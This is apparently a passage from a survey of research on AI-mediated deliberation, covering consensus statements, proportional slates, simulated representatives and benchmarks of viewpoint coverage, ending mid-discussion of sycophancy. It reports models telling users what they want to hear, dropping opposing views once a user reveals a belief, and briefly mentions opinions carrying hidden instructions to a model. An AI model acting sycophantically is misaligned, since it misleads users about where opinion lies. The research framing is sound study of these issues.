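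*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations, and just over 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This is a small advantage, since 50% would be a tie. Tessler and colleagues consider the machine's speed and its potential for larger groups more important than outperforming human mediators.

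People preferred the revised statements to the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra effort people had put in. Groups were less divided on the question after the process than before. These findings also held in a sample chosen to resemble the UK population. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval.

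The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them. The statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more weight than its share of the group, probably because people who dislike a draft have more to criticise. The critique round may therefore protect minorities better than a change in the voting rule would, but only if the minority is present to write critiques.

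### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics accept these results but question the purpose of the system. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, agrees that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about what kind of agreement a machine produces and whom it includes. According to Zaghouani's summary, Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas didn't want deliberation organised around consensus. An article in Communications of the ACM calls the designers' view of deliberation too simple and warns that wide use of the system could undermine some of deliberation's benefits. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives people a secondary role.

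A more practical objection is that consensus statements can hide disagreement. In Bakker and colleagues' example about speed limits, one of three participants wanted lower limits because fast driving wastes fuel and causes pollution. The chosen statement accepts the current limits, then calls for more education about fuel and pollution. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as a unanimous view.

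In a January 2026 paper, the designers, Tessler and colleagues, respond to several of these concerns, although they don't mention Volpe. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may differ from their deepest beliefs. It can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. The designers see the machine's texts as proposals that people can revise or reject. They concede that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, but they weigh this against the exclusion of everyone who can't get a seat in a face-to-face meeting.

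This is a good answer to the claim that consensus statements must hide disagreement, but a less convincing defence of the tested system, which selects statements for predicted approval and doesn't separately reward them for naming a disagreement. The extra weight given to minority critiques is evidence that the system doesn't simply leave out dissent. But the measure behind this finding compares the statements' content with people's opinions, and the designers call it imperfect because common ground often involves new ways of framing a question.

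More participants could make the problem worse. The tests involved groups of up to five, and Tessler and colleagues worry that larger groups would get short, bland statements. For 1,000 residents, they suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Suppose a fifth of the residents oppose any closure and sit at random. Opponents would have about a 0.6% chance of being the majority at any given table, so probably none of the 100 tables would have an opposing majority. If each table's statement reflected only its majority, the opponents' view would disappear in the first round, and later rounds would have no text from which to recover it.

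Zaghouani proposes two safeguards. Each statement would include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved. The system would also trace each clause to its sources by regenerating the statement without one person's contribution and checking whether the clause disappears. Nobody has tested this design yet, but the first safeguard is easy to add to a prompt. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, compare such statements to a compass, which helps a group find its direction but doesn't set the route. Like the designers, they oppose using the statements as binding decisions.

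### Searching for a fair statement word by word

The Habermas Machine writes complete candidate statements before it applies its voting rule, so if every candidate favours the majority, no voting rule can pick a fair one. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) instead applies a fairness rule while the model is writing.

They represent each member of a group by a copy of Llama 3.1 8B whose prompt contains that person's opinion. For any text, each copy gives the probability that it would have written the next fragment itself. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the member's score for the text so far:

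Uᵢ = Σ log πᵢ(next fragment | text so far)

At every step, the program tries several continuations, scores each by its lowest Uᵢ, and keeps the best four partial statements. A second version looks four fragments ahead before choosing one. This helps because a program that looks only at the next fragment may choose noncommittal words when a few more words would have let it make a definite point with a suitable qualification.

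Blair and Larson tested these methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured the perplexity of the finished statement for the member it fits worst. A perplexity of 2.87 means that the member's copy of Llama gave each fragment a typical probability of 1/2.87, or 35%. A perplexity of 15.69 means about 6%.

| Method | Perplexity for the worst-matched member |
|---|---|
| Keeping the four best partial statements | 2.87 |
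| Looking four fragments ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt with prompts | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

This comparison is strongly biased towards the new methods, because Llama both guides their search and scores the result. The original machine's statements came from Chinchilla, and Llama may assign a lower probability to Chinchilla's style whatever opinion the statements express. No people rated the statements. In a separate check on statements about abortion, Llama's scores were only weakly related to 42 people's ratings, although the match improved as the model was given more of each person's opinion.

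Blair and Larson also prove a fairness guarantee for a lottery over statements, but not for a single statement. Their lottery is in the "core", meaning that no subgroup could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements as it liked. A program finds such a lottery by maximising the product of all the members' expected scores. If each of the three camps in the city valued only its own position, the best lottery would choose "yes" 50% of the time, exemptions 30% and "no" 20%. This is another example of distributional pluralism, because the lottery is fair to the camps but whoever reads the result sees a statement from only one of them. A slate of several statements could represent all the camps without a lottery.

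### Models that take part on someone's behalf

Writing opinions and critiques takes time, so some researchers have tried having a model write them for absent people. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a person's critique of a draft statement. They argue that a good representative doesn't need to use the person's own words, as long as the group reaches an equally good outcome for everyone.

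The data came from 2,290 participants in the Habermas Machine studies. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on real critiques, then tested them on new people and questions. Each model read a person's opinion and the draft statement, then wrote a critique for that person. A mediator model wrote one revised statement from the real critiques and another after the researchers replaced one or all of them with the model's critiques. Critiques from models that had not been fine-tuned led to revised statements with clearly lower predicted agreement. Critiques from the fine-tuned models lowered predicted agreement little or not at all.

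In an example about a wealth tax, the participant warned that rich people would leave the country if the tax was too severe. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model generated the same warning. The smaller model's output only expressed agreement with the draft and praised its nuance, so the objection would have been lost.

No participant in the study confirmed that a critique spoke for them, because models predicted the agreement and judged the statements. Replacing a single critique is also a weak test, because the researchers noticed that the mediator tends to disregard critiques that are very different from the others. A bad representative therefore does little harm, but an unusual person with a good representative may not have much influence either.

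On Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent interviews each user and stores what it learns in a text file. The agent can then join discussions without asking the user, write opinions, propose statements and rank other agents' statements. The site picks a winning statement by the Schulze method and recalculates the winner whenever something changes. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

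Opinions that the agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. Average similarity within a discussion was 0.75 without an interview and 0.65 with one (1 means the same content). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer files on their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who completed one may differ from the rest, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the gap suggests that the agents were partly giving the model's default answer on a topic instead of the user's opinion.

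Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email pointed out an action they might want to check. Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the site can't distinguish them from people who never looked.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing the final statement in ten discussions. They used two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to rate how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's own method produced the most representative statements, but they were vague, and the two judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. Simply asking a model for one specific statement raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9.

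The researchers conclude that a designer has to trade specificity against representativeness. The results for vague statements support this, but the results for specific statements depended heavily on the judge. Specific statements beat an ordinary model-written summary in only 26% of comparisons with the OpenAI judge, but in 87% with the Anthropic judge. A designer would need to test with real users to settle whether specific statements are less representative.

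### How easily simulated groups agree

If models stand in for every member of a group, they may reach agreement that real people would not. Shao (2026) measured this in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, using records of 100 human groups working on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each simulated participant the answer a real participant had chosen before the discussion, then let the simulated groups discuss the puzzle.

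A fair comparison is difficult because about 20% of the people never posted, while the simulated participants almost always did. Shao therefore looked at the 45 groups in which everyone had posted. In 51% of these groups, all members ended up giving the same answer. The simulated versions did so 85% of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96% of the time in reasoning mode. A second way of matching the groups gave nearly the same gaps, of 34 and 44 percentage points.

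Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, 99% of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Telling the simulated participants to stay faithful to their roles reduced agreement, from 99% to 82% in chat mode. Reminding them of their original answer on every turn did not improve the results further.

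But a contested question has no correct answer, unlike a logic puzzle. Shao also simulated five classroom groups, with 20 students in total, discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring. The error was in the opposite direction, with the simulated groups converging less than the students had. The sample is far too small to establish a pattern, but the reversal means that a builder can't correct simulated agreement by subtracting a fixed amount.

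### When there is no group to ask

A chatbot answering an unknown resident has none of the opinions that these systems start from. The builder can take some from a survey or public consultation, or generate them by persona prompting, and then run the same steps. But the reader will not have contributed any of them. Every reader is therefore like the people whose opinions Bakker and colleagues left out, and those people agreed with the statements less. The difference was modest, about half a point out of seven, but they had the same background as the rest of their group. It could be larger for someone whose view is missing from the builder's list altogether.

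The choice of simulated members can also decide the outcome. In the example with three residents, using the minimum selects S2. If a model invents a fourth resident who rates S2 at 2 and the other statements at 4, the result switches to S3, even though no real person has changed their mind. A builder who uses the minimum should therefore first check that every persona describes a view people actually hold. The average is less sensitive to one odd persona, but near-duplicate personas distort it just as near-duplicate community models do, so the average needs weights based on real survey shares.

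The critique round is harder to replace. Jarrett and colleagues' models could write useful critiques, but each had the person's own opinion to work from. Without that opinion, a model may raise stereotyped objections and miss what would bother real people. There is also nobody to accept or reject the final text, so the answer should present agreement as a prediction, for example by calling the text "a proposal that might be acceptable to most residents". It should also say who would probably still object and why. For a single reader who wants advice, such a proposal works better at the end of an Overton answer than in place of one.

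A small test with real people can catch the worst errors. The builder should show the statement to people from the group most likely to reject it, since a sample of all residents would contain few of them. If 70% of the opponents of closure would reject a statement, the chance that more than half of 20 randomly chosen opponents would accept it is only about 2%.

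## Condensing many opinions into a short list or a summary

A consultation on the city centre might collect hundreds of written opinions, and residents who oppose any closure may reject every consensus statement a model can write. The builder can then produce a slate or a summary instead. A slate is a short list of statements that together represent the population, and a summary is a continuous text that reports what people said.

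### Why the most popular statements make a poor list

Suppose a program must pick five statements to represent the opinions of 100 residents. 55 want the centre closed to cars, 25 want it closed with exemptions, and 20 want no closure. Each resident approves only of statements from their own camp. If the program picks the five statements with the most approvals, all five can be versions of full closure, because each version gets 55 approvals. The other 45 residents would then approve of none of the statements chosen.

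Proportional representation gives each group a share of the slate that matches its share of the population. With k places for n people, any n/k people who share a view can claim one place, which here means any 20 residents. Supporters of full closure can claim two places, with 15 people left over. Supporters of exemptions can claim one, with five left over, and opponents can claim one. The fifth place has to represent the 20 people left over from the first two camps.

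Justified representation is a basic rule from voting theory for choosing a slate of k statements to represent n people. If n/k people all approve of some statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the slate. Fish, Gölz and colleagues show in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) that this rule is too weak. A slate of three can satisfy it while giving one statement to two thirds of the people and two statements to the remaining third.

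Their stricter rule, balanced justified representation, assigns each person to one statement, with the same number of people assigned to each statement. The slate fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement θ or higher but all rate their assigned statement below θ. In the example with three statements, the slate fails because half of the majority would be assigned a statement they reject.

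Counting only one statement per person also discourages vagueness. For example, if a slate has two statements and represents two people, each person might give a 3 to a statement of their own precise view, a 0 to a statement of the other's, and a 2 to either of two vague statements. The balanced rule would select the two precise statements, while a rule that adds up each person's ratings would select the two vague ones, because 2 + 2 is more than 3 + 0.

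### How generative social choice builds a slate

Ordinary voting rules choose from a fixed list of candidates. In generative social choice, a language model writes the candidates and predicts how people would rate them. Fish and colleagues use two kinds of request, which they call queries:

- A discriminative query takes what one person has written and a new statement, and returns the rating that person would probably give it.
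- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement with the highest possible r-th best rating in that group. If r is 20, the query looks for a statement that makes its 20th-keenest supporter as happy as possible.

For 100 people and five statements, the selection loop works as follows:

1. Use a generative query to find the statement with the highest 20th-best rating among the people who remain, and add it to the slate.
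2. Use discriminative queries to predict how much each remaining person agrees with it.
3. Remove the 20 people who agree most.
4. Repeat until the slate has five statements.

Removing people after each statement prevents the majority from filling the whole list. Two statements for full closure account for 40 of its 55 supporters, and the remaining 15 are too few for a third. After one statement each for exemptions and for no closure, the last statement has to suit the 20 people left, and might propose a closure that starts with temporary exemptions.

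If both queries work perfectly, the slate always satisfies balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5. All 20 are still present at the start of the first round in which the loop removes one of them, so the generative query could return their statement. Whatever statement it returns must therefore have a 20th-highest rating of at least 5, so the person removed rates it at least 5.

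This guarantee is certain to protect only one member of the group. The other 19 may get statements they like less, but they are then too few to claim a place by themselves. Fish and colleagues prove that a stronger guarantee, under which no 20 people would all prefer some other statement to their own, is sometimes impossible.

The guarantee also assumes that the model can read everyone's opinions at once. If it could read only 16 of the 100 at a time, no procedure could guarantee a fair slate, however many queries it made. The proof uses contrived populations in which every small group has a statement that its members love and nobody else does. When opinions have more structure, random samples are enough, and their size doesn't depend on the size of the population. But the required sample size grows with k⁴, which is 625 for five statements, and other factors multiply it, so the result is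 more useful for a national consultation than for a few hundred opinions.

### Testing the slates on new people

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o for both queries. To predict how a person would rate a statement, they gave the model that person's answers to a survey on abortion and ratings of four example statements. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

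The generative query was harder because GPT-4o struggled to find groups of people who might agree, though it wrote good statements once it had such a group. The researchers therefore used a clustering program to form the groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. In Fish and colleagues' earlier version, statements for large mixed groups tended to be bland.

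That version included a first pilot, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The researchers condensed the views of 100 US residents into five statements and showed them to 100 new people. They then matched each statement to 20 of the new people, and 75 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

The second pilot, in August 2024, was about abortion. It again used 100 people to produce the slate and 100 new people to rate it. Both samples resembled the US population in gender and 2020 vote. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote five statements directly from all the survey responses.

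| Result among the 100 new people | Selection loop | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of a person's assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group that a statement from the other slate would serve better | 5 | 9 |

The last row uses the balanced rule, under which a group needs 20 people to have a valid complaint. Neither slate failed, but the researchers could check each one only against the other's five statements. The loop's advantage is small, so a builder could reasonably start with the direct prompt. Both slates' ratings are also inflated, because the researchers assigned people to statements after seeing their ratings and chose the assignment with the highest average.

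Still, this evidence is encouraging for a chatbot with unknown users, because the people who rated the slate, like most of a chatbot's readers, hadn't contributed to it.

Three of the loop's five statements said almost the same thing, that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. One said it should be illegal in most cases, and one was in between. This matches the first sample, in which about 60 people preferred one of the two example statements in favour of broad legality. About eight others preferred legal abortion in the first trimester with restrictions afterwards. None of the five statements expressed their view, because they were too few.

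Near-duplic
ates show that a camp is large, but they take up space that could go to another view. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adds a condition to the balanced rule. A slate fails if it would remain proportional after one of its opinions was swapped for another that isn't a near-duplicate of the rest.

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also vote on statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the model's slate only if none of these statements revealed an overlooked group large enough to claim a place. This would help catch prediction errors and the effects of malicious input, such as an opinion containing hidden instructions to the model.

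### Word limits and imperfect predictions

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Each person controls an equal share of the words. If 100 residents have a 200-word slate, 20 opponents of closure control enough words for a 40-word statement. A group of ten controls enough for a 20-word statement, although it would be too small to claim a place on a slate of five statements.

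The program starts at the highest rating and looks for a statement with enough supporters at that level to justify its length. It adds the statement, removes the supporters it counted toward that length, and moves down a level when no more statements qualify. Each opinion therefore gets space in proportion to how common it is. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, the majority's view gets 90% of the words.

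Boehmer and colleagues also work out what remains of the guarantee when the queries make mistakes. They describe the mistakes with four numbers:

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- δ is how many points the support for a generated statement may fall short of the level requested.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that a generated statement attracts.
- μ is the share of the word limit within which the model effectively searches, since GPT-4o often writes less than it may.

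The guarantee then allows a shortfall of 2β + δ rating points and covers only groups at least 1/(γμ) times the size normally required. If β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.8, a group that would normally need 20 people now needs 32, and the guarantee ensures only that at least one member's statement is within 3 points of what the group could have had. On the scale from the abortion pilot, 3 points is the difference between "exceptionally" and "well".

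These figures may be optimistic, because they use the average error in that pilot, 0.93, for β, which is the largest error. In the worst case, no procedure can reduce the shortfall in ratings, and the bound on group size is also close to the best possible. In simulations, however, the slates were much more proportional than these bounds guarantee.

The researchers' software, PROSE, needs only a piece of text from each person. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a limit of 160 words, and on suggestions from 41 people for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words. The table gives the average predicted rating of a person's assigned statement, on a scale from 1 to 6.

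| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| One statement per cluster of similar texts | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

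PROSE came first every time, although its lead over two of the other methods on the obesity drug could be due to chance. GPT-4o rated these slates, using different instructions from those it followed inside PROSE. Because no people rated them, the results are weaker evidence than the pilots with real participants. PROSE also took 31 to 65 minutes per slate, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

### Choosing a few simulated people while the user waits

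*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies proportional representation to live chatbot answers. It builds on a system in which a chatbot, when asked a contested question, identifies a relevant population, such as the user's country, and consults simulated members of it. The paper's method chooses which members to consult, perhaps 10 out of 1,000. A group of 300 members with similar preferences then has a claim to three of the ten places.

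If the program already has all 1,000 replies, it gives each simulated person one unit of budget and gradually lowers the rating that counts as approval. As soon as the people who approve of a reply have 100 units left between them, the program selects that reply and deducts 100 units from their budgets. To save time, the practical version first predicts each person's viewpoint, then asks only the chosen ten to reply.

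On political questions and personal dilemmas from Reddit, this method met the proportionality standard more often than random selection or ordinary clustering. But Kraiczy and colleagues checked whether the chosen replies represented the other simulated people, not real ones. They left the final step, merging the ten replies into one answer, for future work.

### Which opinions summaries leave out

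An ordinary prompt for a summary doesn't ensure that any group's opinions are included. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures the effect with DeliberationBank, a dataset of opinions on ten questions about public policy, technology and social life. For each question, 300 people in the US wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000. Five models then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

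Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion and rated a summary on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict a person's ratings from their opinion and the summary. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

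DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The average across the four criteria ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. Scores rose with the number of opinions in the input, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference.

To find neglected opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. They also used a program to find unusual opinions, whose content differed greatly from that of others with the same stance or topic. For example, one person argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race.

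The table shows how much lower these opinions scored on representation than the rest. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, and the last column uses this conversion.

| Opinions | Gap in score | Gap in points out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority, tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.6 |
| Self-described minority, how AI has changed people's lives | About 0.02 | About 0.2 |
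| Unusual opinions, average over ten questions | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| Randomly chosen opinions, average over ten questions | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The average gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so choosing a better model is unlikely to remove it. The gaps are modest, but they are averages, so a summary could cover most unusual opinions well and still omit a few entirely. DeliberationJudge may also be worse at recognising unusual arguments in a summary, which could account for part of the gap.

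The two groups of opinions hardly overlapped. Many people who thought they were in a minority had written something quite ordinary, often with phrases such as "I'm not sure", while people with unusual arguments often didn't know their arguments were unusual. Neither group matches the minority side of a debate. Since the program searched for unusual tariff opinions within each stance, it could flag a supporter with a strange reason and miss an opponent with a typical one. A builder who worries about the 20% who oppose closing the city centre should therefore also compare scores by position.

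### Turning a slate into one answer

A summary is easier to use for a reader who wants one answer. It can explain how the positions relate and which facts are in dispute, while a short list presents separate statements, some of which may be similar. The advantage of a short list is that a rule selects the statements, and anyone with the ratings can check whether the rule was followed.

A slate shows the size of each camp through the number or length of the statements representing it. This is imprecise when the slate is short. If residents divide 50/30/20, five places would have to split into 2.5, 1.5 and 1, while ten split exactly into 5, 3 and 2. A 200-word limit gives the camps 100, 60 and 40 words. But readers who don't know that space reflects camp size may mistake repeated statements for padding or not notice that one passage is longer.

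A summary usually indicates how many people hold each opinion with words such as "most" and "some", which a model can choose without counting anyone. The builder should have a program count the people who hold each opinion and give the model the numbers to include. The counts should come from people's own opinions or ratings, not from which statement on a slate they were assigned to. In the abortion pilot, each statement on the slate represented 20 people, but only about 15 people in the first sample preferred the example closest to the statement against legal abortion.

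A builder can use a slate as the outline for a summary. The program selects the statements, merges near-duplicates and adds the counts, and the model writes a short passage on each position. Someone then has to check that the summary includes every position, since about half of the comments in Modular Pluralism were not reflected in the merged answer. Views with too few supporters to make the slate need a separate line if the answer is meant to cover every reasonable position.

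Revel and Pénigaud describe texts of this kind as "reasonable representations", which respond to real opinions but are fallible interpretations of them. The answer should therefore also state whether its counts come from a random sample or only from people who volunteered their opinions, and give the margin of error for a random sample.

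## Testing whether an answer represents people's views

An answer about the city centre can list several positions, with a count for each, and still omit one that residents hold or include one that nobody holds. Coverage detects the omissions and validity detects the additions. Wu and Bodhwani define both by comparing M, the set of viewpoints in the model's answer, with H, a reference set of viewpoints that people support:

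coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

The bars stand for the number of viewpoints in a set, and M ∩ H contains the viewpoints that appear in both sets. Both figures depend on the rule for matching viewpoints that are worded differently.

### Why coverage needs validity

Suppose a survey finds six viewpoints on closing the centre to cars. One answer lists four of them, while another lists all six along with 24 arguments that no resident would make.

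| Answer | Viewpoints listed | Matches | Coverage | Validity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 4 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Long | 30 | 6 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |

The long answer has better coverage, although four fifths of its contents are invented. The last column combines coverage and validity as F1 = 2 × coverage × validity / (coverage + validity), which is low if either is low.

Validity is reliable only if someone first merges different wordings of the same viewpoint. If the long answer stated each of its six real viewpoints four times, its apparent validity would rise from 20% to 50%. Validity also falls when an answer includes real viewpoints that a small survey missed, because the formula counts them as invented. A builder should therefore show unmatched viewpoints to people before counting them as invalid.

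### How OvertonBench asks people if they feel represented

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask people directly instead of matching sentences. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are about US politics, and 45 come from PRISM and cover everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

The researchers recruited 1,208 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person received three random questions, which works out at about 60 people per question, and did three things for each:

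1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"
3. They voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

A program then grouped people who had voted alike, using a method from Polis, an online tool for mapping opinions. It compared two people only on statements both had voted on, and chose the number of groups separately for each question. Each group represents one viewpoint. People approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups reflect real differences, but their views overlap.

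An answer covers a viewpoint if the group that holds it gives the answer an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The unweighted score is the share of groups whose viewpoints are covered, averaged over the questions. The weighted score weights each group by its number of members.

The program found six groups on whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied two of them, the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a 5% group with a mixed position. Its unweighted score is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted score is about 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. The other seven models scored zero because their answers satisfied none of the groups, including the majority.

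### What the eight models scored

The models date from late 2024 to April 2025. These scores adjust for differences in difficulty between questions.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
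| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 0.35–0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models satisfied its holders gives a score of 0.687, so nearly a third of the viewpoints had no adequate answer from any model. On the unweighted measure, only Gemma differed significantly from the average over all 60 questions. The choice of questions mattered more than the choice of model, as DeepSeek V3 was the best model on everyday questions and the worst on political ones.

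The weighted results are worse than they look, because a system that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored less than that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier. The rating question may also lower scores, because an answer that gives every side some space can leave everyone only partly satisfied. If all three camps in the city rated a balanced answer 3, its coverage would be zero, while an answer that argued only for full closure could earn a 5 from half the residents.

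When groups are very small, a few people can change the unweighted score substantially. On a question about gay conversion therapy, DeepSeek R1 satisfied four of the 13 groups and Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied two, so R1's unweighted score was twice as high. But their weighted scores were 0.852 and 0.820, a difference of about two people out of 60. Each of the two extra groups was apparently a single person. Builders who use this method should set a minimum group size or always report both scores.

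The cut-off of 4 also affects the ranking. With cut-offs from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but the typical rank correlation with the original order was 0.64. With eight models, that means about five of the 28 pairs of models switched order.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also evaluated three newer models, but only on the political questions and with an automated judge instead of people. Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 0.348. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, scored 0.327 and 0.188. The older o4-mini scored 0.362 in the same comparison, so the newer models were not clearly better.

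OvertonBench doesn't measure validity. A participant may give a full score to an answer that represents their own view, even if it also contains five views that nobody holds.

### How high a score could be

The theoretical maximum for coverage is 1, but even human writing may not reach it. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* sets a more realistic target by measuring how well one sample of human writing covers another. The researchers used a sentence transformer to measure the distance from each human text to its 15th-nearest neighbour, and took the median of these distances as a radius. A human text counts as covered if at least one model text lies within that radius of it.

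For Harry Potter fan fiction, a second sample of human passages covered 89% of the first, while the same number of passages from five small open models covered 47% on average. These figures depend heavily on the radius. The models reached 36% of the human level with a smaller radius and 70% with a larger one. The comparison with people is therefore more informative than the raw percentage.

The study pairs coverage with an "in-boundary rate", the share of model texts that lie within the radius of some human text. This resembles validity, but it measures similarity to what people wrote, not whether anyone endorses it. Models scored 97% and people 90%, because the models mostly wrote passages close to the centre of the human range. A very high validity score can thus be a sign that a model is sticking to typical answers. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage from 40% to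 53% and lowered the in-boundary rate by only about one point. Pooling several models also increased coverage, but each extra model added less.

A builder can apply the same idea to opinions by collecting views from a second, equally large sample of residents and checking what share of the reference viewpoints they mention. If these residents mention 85% of the viewpoints, a model that covers 80% is doing well.

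### Breaking crowd discussions into separate claims

OvertonBench needs new ratings from people for every new answer. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, use existing discussions instead. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 Reddit threads from three communities, on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Their test, PLURALEVAL, works in four steps:

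1. A program splits each comment into "atomic" opinions, each of which makes one point.
2. It groups opinions that make the same point and summarises each group as one viewpoint.
3. The tested model lists a set number of opinions on the topic, for example ten, in a single reply.
4. A judge model decides which of the reference viewpoints the reply contains.

The first step matters because a single comment can contain several views. The comment "I'd close the centre, but only if the buses improve, and disabled drivers need an exemption" contains three points, and an answer might include only one.

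The last step lets a builder calculate coverage and validity, which the paper calls recall and precision. But the number of opinions requested limits coverage. If a thread has 15 viewpoints and the model may list only ten, coverage can't exceed 67%. Asking for a list also tests what a model can produce on request, not what it includes in an ordinary answer, so the two benchmarks complement each other.

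Reddit users vote on comments, so Mundada and colleagues can also test whether models can identify which opinions are popular. They add up the votes for the comments behind each viewpoint, then ask a model which of two viewpoints has more. Votes are only a rough guide to public opinion, partly because people also vote for jokes and good writing. If an answer used these totals to state shares of opinion, it would have to describe them as shares of Reddit votes.

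### What happens when the user reveals a belief

Mundada and colleagues found that coverage fell systematically when the prompt revealed what the user believed, and opposing views were the most likely to be left out. Models also became worse at judging which views were popular. On threads about personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 identified the more popular of two viewpoints 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. The user's opinion should have made no difference, since the votes were the same in both cases.

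This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark of social sycophancy in 11 models, found that models affirmed either side of a moral conflict, depending on which side the user took. Agreement with one user doesn't prove sycophancy, because the model may simply lean that way. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) therefore presents both sides of each topic in separate conversations and records how often a model agrees:

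| Topic | Agreed with one side | Agreed with the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100% | 95% |
| City or country | 90% | 90% |
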